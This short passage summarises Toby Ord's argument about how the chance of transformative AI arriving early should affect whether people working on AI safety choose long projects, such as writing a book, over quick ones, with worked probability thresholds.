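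Ord thinks governments and the wider world should do more to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project, assuming AI didn't arrive first. For someone who puts the chance at one in two, the book would have to do more than twice as much good. Ord also says that work done now may be worth more because few people are doing it, which would raise these thresholds. Even so, he guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years should stay with it about half the time.
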